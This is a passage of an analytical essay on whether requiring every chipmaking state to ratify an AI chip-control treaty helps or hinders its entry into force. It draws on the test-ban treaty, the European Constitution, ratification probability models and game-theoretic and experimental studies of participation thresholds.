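In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations. Ramaker then chose criteria that India could not escape so easily. The new list would include any state that was a participating member of the Conference on Disarmament, the body negotiating the treaty, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor tables. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from a disarmament institute, calls the camouflage in such lists "pretty thin".

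The longer list also gave a veto to 36 states that were not the target. Bangladesh, for instance, had no nuclear ambitions but warned that its decision would depend on "budgetary arithmetic". Even if each of the 36 had a 99 per cent chance of ratifying, there was only a 70 per cent chance that all of them would.

India was a much larger obstacle. It wanted the treaty to include a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers would not accept, and it saw the entry clause as coercion. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* gives the legal argument that no treaty's entry into force can depend on the signature of a state that dissents from it. India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor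 later".

The drafters therefore kept a state on the list after it had announced its refusal. Under the product rule, one factor close to zero makes the result close to zero, whatever the other 43 states do. Johnson reports that British officials had apparently hoped a strict clause would reassure Pakistan into signing, and that India would then not want to be the only one outside the treaty. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia, warned at the time that the clause would make accession an explosive issue in Indian politics. Perkovich's view proved more accurate, since neither country has signed.

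### Why four-fifths is not enough

The nuclear test ban treaty had 179 ratifications after Tonga joined in the summer of 2026. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine required states that are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia has revoked its ratification. The other 35 of the 44 required states, or about 80 per cent, have ratified.

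If 44 independent states each had an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the expected number of ratifications would be 35, almost exactly the actual number. The chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 1 in 18,000. Even if each state had a 99 per cent chance, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 64 per cent. A treaty can therefore have a high rate of ratification and never enter into force.

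The simple model fits the number of missing states but doesn't explain which states are missing. Of the eight states that the clause was meant to bind, only France and the United Kingdom have ratified, compared with 33 of the other 36. If the nine missing states were a random sample from the list, the chance of six or more coming from those eight would be about 1 in 3,500.

Nearly all of the other 36 states had already promised, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by agreeing not to test them. The eight were on the list because they could test, and they had the most to give up. Several of the eight are also waiting for one another. Pakistan has said it will join when India does, China has given the impression of waiting for the United States, and Johnson describes the reasons Egypt, Iran and Israel have for not ratifying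 as linked.

A list of chokepoint states would have a similar bias, because drafters would choose states whose firms make the goods the treaty restricts. The share of all countries that ratify a typical treaty is therefore a poor estimate of a chokepoint state's chance of ratifying. But the test-ban record probably exaggerates the difficulty for a chip treaty among the United States and its allies, because that treaty would need five or six ratifications and would not list a state that had already refused.

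An earlier nuclear treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, required ratification by only three states, all of them willing. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had negotiated the treaty themselves, and it was in force within three months. China and France, the main absentees, could not delay it. A chip treaty that had to include China as well as America's allies would lie somewhere between the two cases.

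### Thirty years of waiting

The test-ban treaty's record also contradicts the assumption that every state will ratify given enough time. Even with a mean wait of ten years, the exponential model would leave only about two of the 44 required states missing after thirty years. At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified, including 35 from the required list. The total has since grown by 31, but the number from the list is still 35. Most listed states ratified in the first dozen years and hardly any of the rest have since, which looks more like lasting opposition in a few states than a steady monthly chance of ratifying in all of them.

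But a state that delays ratification may not be refusing it. Indonesia signed the CTBT early but still had not ratified it when Johnson wrote. By 2012 Indonesia had ratified, which raised the number of required states that had done so to 36, according to the U.S. State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012).

The American case is harder to classify because the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999 but could still approve it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Johnson hoped for a second vote under President Obama and estimated that approval would need about eight Republican senators as well as every Democrat, but the Senate has never held that vote. A chip treaty that had to wait 27 years for a second vote would be of little use.

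Signing a treaty is real but imperfect evidence that a state will ratify it. Of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 41 signed, and 36 of those, or 88 per cent, ratified at some point. If five chokepoint states each had the same independent chance of ratifying after signing, the probability that all five would ratify would be 52 per cent. Some of the states that signed but never ratified had seemed keen. The United States signed first, and Iran and Israel signed within a week.

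A state's chances of ratifying also change over time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) ("A treaty untested by time") describes how US policy shifted. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, the Biden administration reversed that policy on paper but did not act on the change, and in October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume nuclear testing.

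Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The waiting-time calculation assumed that ratification is permanent, but a state can withdraw while it waits for the others. If four of the five states in the chip example have ratified and each has a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, the chance that all four ratifications survive a ten-year wait for the fifth is 45 per cent.

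## Correlated and independent domestic risks

If five states each have an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the product rule gives a 33 per cent chance that all five will. That figure is right only if their decisions are independent. Ratifications are positively correlated if learning that one state has ratified should raise your estimate that another will, and negatively correlated if it should lower it. As before, the percentages in the worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

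### How far correlation can move the result

If we know only that each of the five states has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the probability that all five ratify could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, depending on how their refusals overlap. Across 100 equally likely futures, each state refuses in 20. If all five refuse in the same 20 futures, they all ratify in the other 80, and the joint probability is 80 per cent. If the refusals never overlap, the United States could refuse in the first 20 futures, Japan in the next 20, and South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany in 20 each of the remaining 60. Exactly one state then refuses in every future, so the treaty never enters into force, even though the other four ratify each time.

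The probability that every state ratifies can be no higher than the least likely state's chance of ratifying. It can be no lower than 100 per cent minus the sum of the states' chances of refusing, or zero if that sum is more than 100. For five states at 90 per cent each, the joint probability is between 50 and 90 per cent. For four states at 95 per cent and one at 50, it is between 30 and 50 per cent, and 41 per cent if their decisions are independent. Correlation therefore matters less when one state accounts for most of the risk.

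When every chipmaking state must ratify, one refusal blocks the treaty just as five would. For a given chance of refusal in each state, the treaty is therefore more likely to enter into force if refusals tend to occur together, so a drafter should prefer correlated risks to independent ones.

### A good climate and a bad one

Suppose the political climate for a chip treaty is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each state has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying in the good climate and a 65 per cent chance in the bad one, and within each climate the states decide independently. Each state's overall chance is still 80 per cent. The chance that all five ratify is 77 per cent in the good climate and 12 per cent in the bad one, for an overall chance of 44 per cent.

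The size of the increase depends on how much the climates differ. If the two chances were 90 and 70 per cent, the joint probability would be 38 per cent; at 100 and 60 per cent, it would be 54 per cent. Correlation also makes widespread failure more likely. In the original version, the chance that no more than two states ratify is about 12 per cent, twice the figure under independence, so correlation does not help a treaty with a lower threshold in the same way.

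Nobody observes the climate directly, but each decision is evidence about it.

| Ratifications so far, with no refusals | Chance that the climate is good | Chance that the next state ratifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 59% | 83% |
| 2 | 68% | 85% |
| 3 | 76% | 88% |
| 4 | 82% | 90% |

After four ratifications, the fifth state has about a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, although nothing inside that state has changed. If the first state refuses instead, the chance that the climate is good drops to about 13 per cent, and the next state's chance of ratifying falls to about 69 per cent. One refusal changes the estimate much more than one ratification because a refusal is seven times as likely in the bad climate as in the good one, whereas a ratification is only about one and a half times as likely in the good climate as in the bad.

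An analyst's uncertainty can affect the estimate in the same way as correlation between states. Suppose five states decide independently, but you cannot tell whether each has a 70 or a 90 per cent chance of ratifying. The probability that all five ratify is 17 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. If the two cases seem equally likely, your estimate should be the average, 38 per cent, and it should rise with each ratification.

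In this model, the states share a cause but do not influence one another. A diplomat who secured the first ratification by offering an unrelated concession would not make ratification more likely elsewhere. With contagion, legislators in one country are influenced by what other countries do, so that first ratification might lead to others. Contagion and a common cause can produce the same record of ratifications and dates, so they are hard to tell apart afterward.

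### Shared and national risks in chipmaking states

| Risk | States it affects | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Most allies | In August 2025 Washington announced the end of a standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to ship American tools to their plants in China |
| Chinese retaliation | All, or one that Beijing selects | In October 2025 Beijing announced export rules on rare earths that also covered some foreign-made goods, then suspended them in November |
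| Chip-market slump | All, memory producers most | None in 2025–2026; the last memory slump was in 2022–2023 |
| AI incident | All | In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model against about 30 organisations |
| Coalition collapse | One | The Dutch government fell in June 2025 when Geert Wilders's party left over asylum policy |
| Court case | One | South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025 |
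| Rival's gain | Pushes states apart | In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server chips to Chinese data centres, which left the market to competitors such as Samsung |

The first four risks are the most likely to be correlated across countries. American pressure probably matters most, since the same administration would be lobbying in Tokyo, Seoul and The Hague. If it lost interest, all three governments would feel less pressure to ratify, and the United States might not ratify either. This correlation does little additional harm to a treaty that every state must ratify, because an American refusal would block it anyway.

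An event in one country can also weaken a pressure that several countries share. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not authorise many of the tariffs President Trump had been using against trading partners. The ruling reduced Washington's leverage over several other countries.

China could retaliate against just one state. In January 2026 Beijing restricted exports of goods with military uses to Japan alone, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. If China opposed a chip treaty, it would have good reason to concentrate on one vulnerable state. Cutting one state's chance of ratifying from 80 to 40 per cent would halve the probability that all five ratify, provided their decisions were independent.

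It is less clear whether the other two shared risks would help or hinder ratification. In a slump, chipmakers with unsold stock would probably resist limits on their customers, though some might welcome controls that also restrained their rivals. An accident that frightened every government would make ratification more likely, but an attack that some governments blamed on another listed state might divide them.

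The Dutch government's collapse was unrelated to chips, which makes it a good example of a national risk. Several governments can still fall in the same year by chance, though people may look for a common explanation.

Commercial rivalry could make ratifications negatively correlated. If controls on American memory chips created sales for South Korean firms, those firms would have a new reason to lobby against joining. If two states each have an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that both ratify is 64 per cent when their decisions are independent and could fall no lower than 60 per cent, so rivalry between one pair has a limited effect. The reduction could be much larger if ratification by any of the five states made the others less likely to ratify. An all-must-ratify rule weakens firms' motive to lobby against joining, because the treaty doesn't restrict anyone's sales until every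 listed state has joined.

### Do states follow one another?

Most of the evidence on influence comes from environmental treaties. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) argue that signatures matter because domestic veto players often know too little to judge how important a treaty is. When several well-informed governments sign in public, legislators elsewhere can take this as a sign that the problem is serious. They modelled this argument as a formal game and tested it on 126 environmental agreements. States were more likely to ratify a treaty when its signatories included countries that were well informed, either in general or about the issue.

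Chokepoint states know a great deal about chips, so their signatures might influence a parliament that has to vote on inspections it barely understands. But how informative the signatures are depends on why the states signed. A Dutch legislator would learn something from both Japan's and South Korea's signatures if each country's own experts had studied the risks first, but if both countries signed under American pressure, the second signature would add little to the first.

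Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, tried to estimate how much each state's ratification raises or lowers every other state's chance of ratifying. Their model covered environmental agreements open for ratification worldwide between 1972 and 2000 and allowed influence to take up to three years. They then recalculated its predictions as if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. Russia's predicted chance of ratifying by 2000 was about 40 per cent without American ratification and 85 per cent with it, the largest change for any country.

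If an American ratification had that effect on one state in a chip treaty, it would more than double the joint probability, but there are several reasons not to rely on this figure. Campbell and colleagues say their results are correlational. Their model found no statistically significant direct link from the United States to Russia, and the effect passed through a chain of estimated influences on other countries. Some of the strongest direct links are also hard to explain, such as Kuwait's ratifications making Tajikistan's less likely. The model fitted past ratifications far better than a conventional one, scoring 0.70 against 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it predicted later years only as well or somewhat better.

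The Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019), a summary from the university of several of the researchers, reports that one state's ratification encouraged others to ratify much more often than it discouraged them. However, states were less likely to ratify when others on their continent had done so. Skyler Cranmer, one of the researchers, suggests that they hoped to enjoy their neighbours' cleaner environment without contributing to it. A chip treaty that every chipmaking state must ratify offers no such benefit before it enters into force, so this finding may not carry over.

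More recent work also finds that ratification spreads. Tümer and Güçlü studied 140 countries from 1990 to 2018 and conclude that it spreads mainly through learning from earlier adopters and competition between trading rivals, and less through imitation of cultural peers. Both learning and competition are plausible influences on chipmaking states. If inspections began before the treaty entered into force, a government could see how they worked elsewhere. Its firms might also object less if their competitors were about to accept the same limits.

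Great powers may have less influence over ratification than they once did. *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties* reports that before the Soviet Union fell, both strong and weak countries tended to ratify after Washington or Moscow had. Afterwards, only weaker countries followed the United States and Russia. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are not weak in this sense, which is a reason to doubt that the American example alone would lead the other chipmaking states to ratify.

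All this assumes that the leading powers want the same treaty. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (Schneider and Urpelainen, 2013) examines a case in which they did not. The European Union promoted the Cartagena Protocol, which regulates trade in genetically modified organisms, while the United States opposed its precautionary approach. Whether other countries ratified varied with their ties to and dependence on each side. A chip treaty could similarly have Washington's support and Beijing's opposition. South Korea, which depends on America for security and sells many of its chips to China, would then face pressure from both sides, while a state with less trade at risk would face it mainly from one. The dispute would be a common cause that pushed the required states in different directions. If Washington and Beijing both backed the treaty,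 their pressure would make the ratifications more positively correlated.

### The European Constitution, 2004–2005

The treaty establishing a constitution for Europe could not enter into force until every European Union member state had ratified it, so the rule was tested in 25 democracies at almost the same time. The treaty would have replaced the Union's existing treaties and introduced new voting rules and a foreign minister. The governments agreed on the text in June 2004 and signed it in October.

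The largest shared risk came from the decision to consult voters. Closa (2004) wrote in *Ratifying the EU Constitution* that most member states had either committed to a referendum or not ruled one out, although only Ireland's constitution explicitly required one. In April 2004, under pressure from the press and the opposition, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised a referendum. The Washington Times (2004) reported a month later that his decision had "inspired other countries to follow suit" and listed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal.

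Blair's promise only partly explains why referendums spread. National rules and demands for a popular vote, which existed in many countries, also contributed. His promise may well have made it harder for other leaders to refuse a referendum, including President Chirac of France, who announced one that July. But Ireland had to hold a vote in any case, and the Danish prime minister had announced his on 1 January, more than three months before Blair. The Dutch referendum came from members of parliament, not the government.

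By January 2005, ten of the 25 EU states planned to hold referendums on the European Constitutional Treaty and fifteen planned to leave ratification to their parliaments. *What Prospects for the European Constitutional Treaty?* (Kurpas, Incerti and Schönlau, 2005) surveyed national experts in the European Policy Institutes Network and expected 22 states to ratify. Lithuania and Hungary had already done so. The paper rated 16 more as "highly likely" to ratify and four, including France and the Netherlands, as "rather likely". It listed Poland and the Czech Republic as uncertain and Britain as "rather unlikely".

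The survey gave no joint probability, and its ratings sound more encouraging than they were. Suppose "highly likely" meant 95 per cent, "rather likely" 80, "unsure" 50 and "rather unlikely" 25. If the states were independent, the chance that all 25 would ratify would be about 1 per cent. Even with the most favourable correlation, it could not exceed Britain's 25 per cent. On these invented numbers, it would be a serious mistake to take "22 of 25" as good news for the treaty.

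Spain voted first, on 20 February, partly because other European leaders reportedly hoped that an early success would encourage countries that were more doubtful. About 77 per cent of voters approved, on a turnout of 42 per cent. Any benefit in France did not last. *Update on the Ratification Debates* (Kurpas, Incerti and colleagues, 2005) reported in May that French support had fallen within ten days from around 60 per cent to below 50. It moved France and the Netherlands to "unsure" and warned that a rejection in one country would change the odds in every later referendum.

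On 29 May, 54.9 per cent of French voters rejected the constitution. Three days later, 61.6 per cent of Dutch voters did the same. The Dutch vote was advisory, but the government had promised to respect the result if turnout passed 30 per cent, and turnout was 62.8 per cent.

There is little evidence that the French rejection led to the Dutch one, although the order of the votes suggests it. Miller (2005), in *The Future of the European Constitution*, a paper for the British Parliament, notes that polls had already suggested that the Dutch would almost certainly vote no. The French result may have widened the margin, but the Dutch would probably have rejected the treaty without it.

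A common cause is also hard to identify. Miller quotes Gisela Stuart, a British politician who had helped draft the constitution and later turned against it. Stuart thought the French were objecting to unemployment, their political elite and competition from the new member states, while the Dutch resented the large countries, disliked the euro's performance and feared more immigration. She nonetheless saw "one common thread", a loss of confidence in political institutions. That explanation is broad enough to fit almost any defeat, and Stuart was not a neutral witness.

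The difference between legislators and voters is stronger evidence. About 85 per cent of Dutch members of parliament supported a treaty that more than 60 per cent of Dutch voters rejected. No parliament that voted on the treaty rejected it, but voters did in two of the four referendums held. Governments that chose referendums exposed themselves to the same risk, even if the grievances behind each vote were national. None of the main chokepoint states ordinarily puts treaties to a referendum, so a chip treaty would probably avoid that risk.

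Forecasters predicted the number of refusals better than they predicted which countries would refuse. Miller records that many observers had expected between one and three states not to ratify at first, usually naming Britain, Ireland and Poland. If "rather likely" meant an 80 per cent chance of ratification, the chance that both France and the Netherlands would refuse was 4 per cent under independence and about 6 per cent in the two-climate model, so correlation does little to explain why the forecast failed. More likely, the January ratings were too high for both countries because they drew heavily on the support of the main parties. The most recent Dutch poll on the constitution that Kurpas and colleagues could cite was more than a year old.

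The clearest case of contagion was Britain's response to the two votes. On 18 April Blair had said that Britain would hold its referendum whatever other countries did, but on 6 June his government postponed the bill that provided for it. Menzies Campbell, the Liberal Democrats' foreign affairs spokesman, said it would be "at best quixotic" to ask voters to endorse a treaty that would not enter into force. Under an all-must-ratify rule, one refusal gives every other government a reason to stop. The refusals also gave Blair a reason to avoid a vote he might well have lost, so Britain's suspension is not evidence that it would otherwise have ratified.

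Some states continued with ratification. Latvia's parliament approved the treaty the day after the Dutch vote, by 71 votes to 5, and Luxembourg's voters approved it in July. Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, publicly urged the others to go on, although Kurpas and Schönlau observed in *Deadlock avoided, but sense of mission lost?* that neither Chirac nor Blair was keen to resume the process. Eventually 16 of the 25 states approved the treaty by parliamentary vote or referendum, while seven, including Denmark, Ireland and Poland, never reached a decision. National court cases can also affect ratification. Both chambers of Germany's parliament had voted in favour, but the president waited for the constitutional court before signing, and Germany never completed ratification.

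The suspensions mattered because a refusal need not be final. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001, and both countries approved them in a second referendum. Britain had also paused ratification after the first Danish vote, then resumed once the other governments had agreed exemptions for Denmark. The constitution was harder to rescue because France and the Netherlands were founding members and because, as Kurpas and colleagues had pointed out in January, a state cannot opt out of voting rules that apply to the whole Union. Exempting a chokepoint state from chip controls would raise a similar difficulty, because the controls would no longer cover the part of the supply chain for which the others had listed that state.

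The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in 2004 that all member states decide on the same day. A single voting day would have prevented an early rejection from influencing or cancelling later votes, but it would not have removed any grievance that voters shared. Governments later dealt with the shared risk more directly. They put much of the constitution's content into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, which every state except Ireland ratified without a referendum. Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after the other governments offered guarantees on matters such as neutrality and taxation. It entered into force that December.

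## How an all-must-ratify rule changes each state's incentives

The product rule treats each state's chance of ratifying as fixed, but the entry rule can change that chance. A government that can benefit from other countries' chip controls without adopting its own has a reason to stay out. It loses that reason if the treaty can't take effect without it. The best argument for requiring every chipmaking state to ratify is that the requirement may make each of them more willing to do so.

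### Lost sales and free-riding

Suppose a treaty limiting sales of high-bandwidth memory binds South Korea before the United States has joined. SK Hynix and Samsung would have to turn customers away, and the American firm Micron could serve them. Legislators in each country therefore have a reason to wait for the other to ratify first. Under an all-must-ratify rule, the limits don't apply to any country's firms until every listed state has ratified, so a state can ratify early without losing sales to competitors in other listed states.

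This protection matters most where firms in the listed states compete with each other. Micron competes with the Korean memory makers, Applied Materials with Tokyo Electron, and TSMC with Samsung. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, so the Dutch government has less to fear from a competitor outside the treaty. The rule doesn't protect against chipmakers in unlisted countries, which could include China's memory makers.

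A state free-rides when it benefits from other states' controls without adopting its own. If chip controls make a dangerous AI system less likely, every country is safer, including one whose firms still sell chips freely. An all-must-ratify rule removes the option to free-ride, because the treaty's controls do not take effect until every listed state has joined.

### A payoff example

Suppose five chokepoint states are deciding whether to join. Each state that joins adopts controls that bring a benefit of 5 to each of the five states, including itself, and a burden of 8 to itself alone. These payoffs, like the other worked figures below, are illustrative. If all five join, each gets 25 − 8, or 17. The table shows one state's payoff from joining or staying out, depending on how many of the other four join.

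| Other states that join | No threshold: join | No threshold: stay out | All must ratify: ratify | All must ratify: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 0 |

Without a threshold, a state is always better off by 3 staying out, because adopting controls gives it 5 and takes away 8. If every government reasons this way, nobody joins and each gets 0, although each could have had 17.

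Under the all-must-ratify rule, once a state's four partners have ratified, its decision alone determines whether the treaty enters into force. Its payoff is then 17 if it ratifies and 0 if it refuses. If any partner has not ratified, its choice makes no difference. Ratifying is therefore never worse than refusing. The treaty can still stall, because if two states each expect the other to refuse, neither gains by ratifying.

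The rule also has a drawback, since four ratifications out of five achieve nothing. Suppose the states decide independently and each would join with probability *p* if there were no threshold. Each state's expected payoff is then 17*p*. If the rule raises the probability to *r*, the expected payoff becomes 17*r*⁵. With *r* at 80 per cent, the rule is an improvement only if *p* is below 33 per cent. If *p* is 60 per cent, the rule is an improvement only if it raises the probability above 90 per cent.

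### When every chokepoint is essential

Now suppose the controls are worthless unless all five states take part, because buyers can get what they need from any state that stays out. Full participation still gives each state 17. But if four states join and the fifth stays out, the fifth gets 0 instead of 20. It would rather join even without a threshold, so it no longer has a reason to free-ride.

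The remaining danger is that a state joins but another does not, in which case the state that joined loses 8 and gains nothing. Without a threshold, a state should join only if it thinks there is more than a 32 per cent chance that all the others will. If four other states each have an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41 per cent, which is enough. At 70 per cent each, it is only 24 per cent. An all-must-ratify rule removes this risk, so it is worth having even if it changes nobody's chance of ratifying. If every state has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, each state's expected payoff is 5.6 under the rule and 1.8 without it.

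Which assumption fits chips better depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has to account for every advanced processor, unmonitored plants in one country could undo much of what monitoring in the others achieves. If it is meant to stop a buyer from building its own supply chain, the countries' controls partly duplicate one another. A buyer that can't get Dutch EUV machines gains little from access to Japanese coatings, so Japan's controls would add little while the Dutch ones held. Japan would then have a stronger motive to free-ride than the 5-and-8 example suggests, and its ratification would mainly insure against a Dutch withdrawal.

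### Would the other states really give up?

The payoff of 0 for refusing assumes that cooperation ends when one state refuses. But the other four could make a new treaty among themselves, which would give each of them 12 and the refusing state 20. A state does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of such a replacement is above 85 per cent.

Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, answers this objection by arguing that economic models predict very small stable groups, so little cooperation would survive. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, explain that the expected group is the smallest one whose members gain anything, because every state the group can do without stays out. In the 5-and-8 example, that group has two members, who get 2 each while each outsider gets 10. A state that expects 10 from refusing still prefers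 to ratify and get 17.

This reply is less convincing for chips, because a government that refused the treaty could expect at least some of today's export controls to continue. It would compare the treaty with those controls rather than with no controls.

### Why states choose a threshold

The 5-and-8 example takes the rule as given, but governments have to agree on it. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why states that would like to free-ride agree to a rule that limits their ability to do so. In their model, states choose the threshold before they decide whether to join. Only some of the states end up joining, and those members need the threshold in order to stay. According to Kohnz, an earlier version of the paper also shows that a group of all the states is stable if the threshold is 100 per cent,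 and gives conditions under which every state would vote for that threshold. According to the earlier version's abstract, states may accept a threshold even when they don't intend to sign, because they can still benefit if it induces others to join.

Kohnz adds uncertainty about what other states want. Each state in the model gains either a little or a lot from polluting and knows only its own gain. Kohnz assumes that states comply if they ratify, and that states can't pay one another to join.

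The best threshold is 100 per cent, and everyone ratifies, if every state would keep polluting without a treaty and even the states with a lot to gain from polluting would rather have nobody pollute than everybody. In the 5-and-8 example, the second condition is that no state's cost exceeds 25.

If the states with a lot to gain will never ratify, Kohnz's advice reverses. When all states decide at once, the best threshold is the lowest one that still makes the willing states ratify. In Kohnz's example, each of seven states has an even chance of being willing, and the best threshold is six. At five, a willing state would rather stay out and gamble that the others will reach the threshold without it. (A threshold of five does slightly better if states can randomise their decisions.) The chance that enough states are willing is only about 6 per cent with a threshold of six, and less than 1 per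 cent with a threshold of seven.

In practice, states ratify one after another and can see who has already ratified. If the threshold is below 100 per cent, early states may hold back in the hope that later ones will ratify and meet it. Kohnz finds that this lowers the total gain whenever some states would never ratify. Under a 100 per cent threshold, no state can rely on a later one to ratify in its place, so the order makes no difference.

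*Sign, then Ratify*, a paper that also uses game theory, concludes instead that the threshold affects what governments negotiate but not whether they ratify, because a state that would refuse to ratify does better not to sign. This may be true of a government that can predict its own legislature. But several states whose ratification was required signed the test-ban treaty and never ratified it.

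### Uncertain legislatures and the strength of the treaty

In *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, Köke and Lange (2017) model negotiators who choose how demanding to make a treaty without knowing what the voter whose vote decides ratification in each country will want. A preliminary version, *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (2013), shows that raising the threshold for entry into force has two opposite effects. Each required state becomes more willing to ratify, because it gets more from the others for the same effort, but more states have to ratify.

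Changing one number in the 5-and-8 example can show this greater willingness to ratify. Suppose a legislature values each participant's controls at 2 instead of 5, while its own state's cost is still 8. If the treaty needs two states, ratifying brings benefits worth 4, which is less than the cost, so the legislature refuses. If the treaty needs all five, ratifying brings benefits worth 10, so it accepts.

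In the preliminary model, the balance between these effects depends on whether the states face the same uncertainty. If all the uncertainty is common to every country, they all accept the treaty or all reject it, and the best threshold is full participation. If each country faces its own uncertainty, a lower threshold can be better. But the model assumes that one state's contribution can fully replace another's, so it probably makes lower thresholds look better than they would be for chokepoint states.

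Köke and Lange find that as negotiators become less certain about the ratification vote at home, they first weaken the treaty, but when they become very uncertain they make it stronger again.

| Uncertainty about the vote | Chance that the strict treaty passes | Chance that the mild treaty passes | Expected value, strict | Expected value, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100 | 70 |
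| Moderate | 60% | 95% | 60 | 67 |
| Very large | 52% | 56% | 52 | 39 |

When negotiators are moderately uncertain how a legislature will vote, weakening the treaty wins many votes and is worth the weaker terms. If they are so uncertain that almost any result is possible, weakening it barely changes the odds of ratification, so they may as well ask for what they want. Negotiators might be this uncertain about chip plants, because most parliaments have never considered foreign inspections of them. A milder text would still help if negotiators can identify one opponent and know what it would accept, as with the small Dutch party in the earlier veto-player example.

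### Laboratory tests

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund tested whether participation thresholds work with human subjects. They put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the group voted on how many members had to join before a coalition could form. Members then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see whether the coalition depended on them. In the basic version, everyone started with 10 units, joining a successful coalition cost 10, and each contribution paid 4.5 to every member of the group. If all six joined, each ended with 27 units, but if no coalition formed, each kept 10.

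In 86 of 120 rounds, groups chose to require all six members to join, and the coalition formed in 82 of them. When groups chose a lower threshold, a coalition formed in 20 of 34 rounds. Overall, subjects earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. In three other experiments with similar incentives but no threshold, the figure was between 22 and 60.5 per cent.

These results are good evidence that people respond to being pivotal. The comparison with lower thresholds is weaker evidence, because groups chose their own thresholds and the more cooperative groups may have chosen six. Everyone gained if the coalition formed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one member prefers that it fail.

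In other sessions, only the first three contributions earned a return, so three members could produce the full benefit while the others kept their money. Groups adopted a threshold of three in 59 rounds, but the coalition formed in only 28 of them. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for that threshold. In the basic version, blocking cost the blocker 3.5 units and each free-rider 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues think the blockers disliked earning less than the free-riders. Under an all-must-ratify rule, no listed state can free-ride, so this resentment shouldn't arise among listed states, though they might resent countries left off the list.

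McEvoy and Stranlund later varied the free-riders' advantage directly. Coalitions formed less often as that advantage grew while the threshold stayed constant. Raising the threshold while holding the advantage constant did not make coalitions form more often, perhaps because larger groups were harder to coordinate.

Two experiments from the 1980s count against the assurance argument. Groups of seven received a shared benefit if enough members gave up $5, and they succeeded less often when five had to give than when three did. A promise to return the money if too few people gave had no significant effect on contributions. An all-must-ratify rule gives states that ratify early much the same assurance. But in the experiments, two or more people could always free-ride, so fear of wasting money was probably not participants' only reason to hold back.

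### Climate delegates and actual treaties

Diplomats seem to judge participation thresholds by more than how well they prevent free-riding. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, asked climate negotiators from around the world which participation rule they wanted for a future treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour a large required membership, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for the treaty to start without them.

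The transition countries' preference is what we would expect from states hoping to free-ride, although they may have just doubted that they could ratify. If chokepoint states behaved similarly, the smaller ones might welcome an all-must-ratify rule because it would make them indispensable, and the United States might resist it. However, survey answers don't commit a government to anything.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, compares participation rules to fundraising in which pledges fall due only if the total reaches a target. It starts from states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. According to its subtitle, such rules "facilitate multilateral treaty ratification". This supports the assurance argument in general, but Kohnz notes that most treaties set thresholds well below 100 per cent. Any benefit from moderate thresholds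 might not extend to a rule that every state must ratify.

Treaty records are also hard to interpret because negotiators choose the ratification threshold to suit the subject. If they reserve strict rules for contentious treaties, states may ratify those treaties slowly even if the rule encourages ratification.

### Legislators may not act as if they were pivotal

The payoff argument depends on legislators comparing the treaty with what would happen if they refused to ratify it. A member of the Dutch parliament might instead compare ASML's sales under the treaty with its sales today, and vote against the treaty whatever other countries do.

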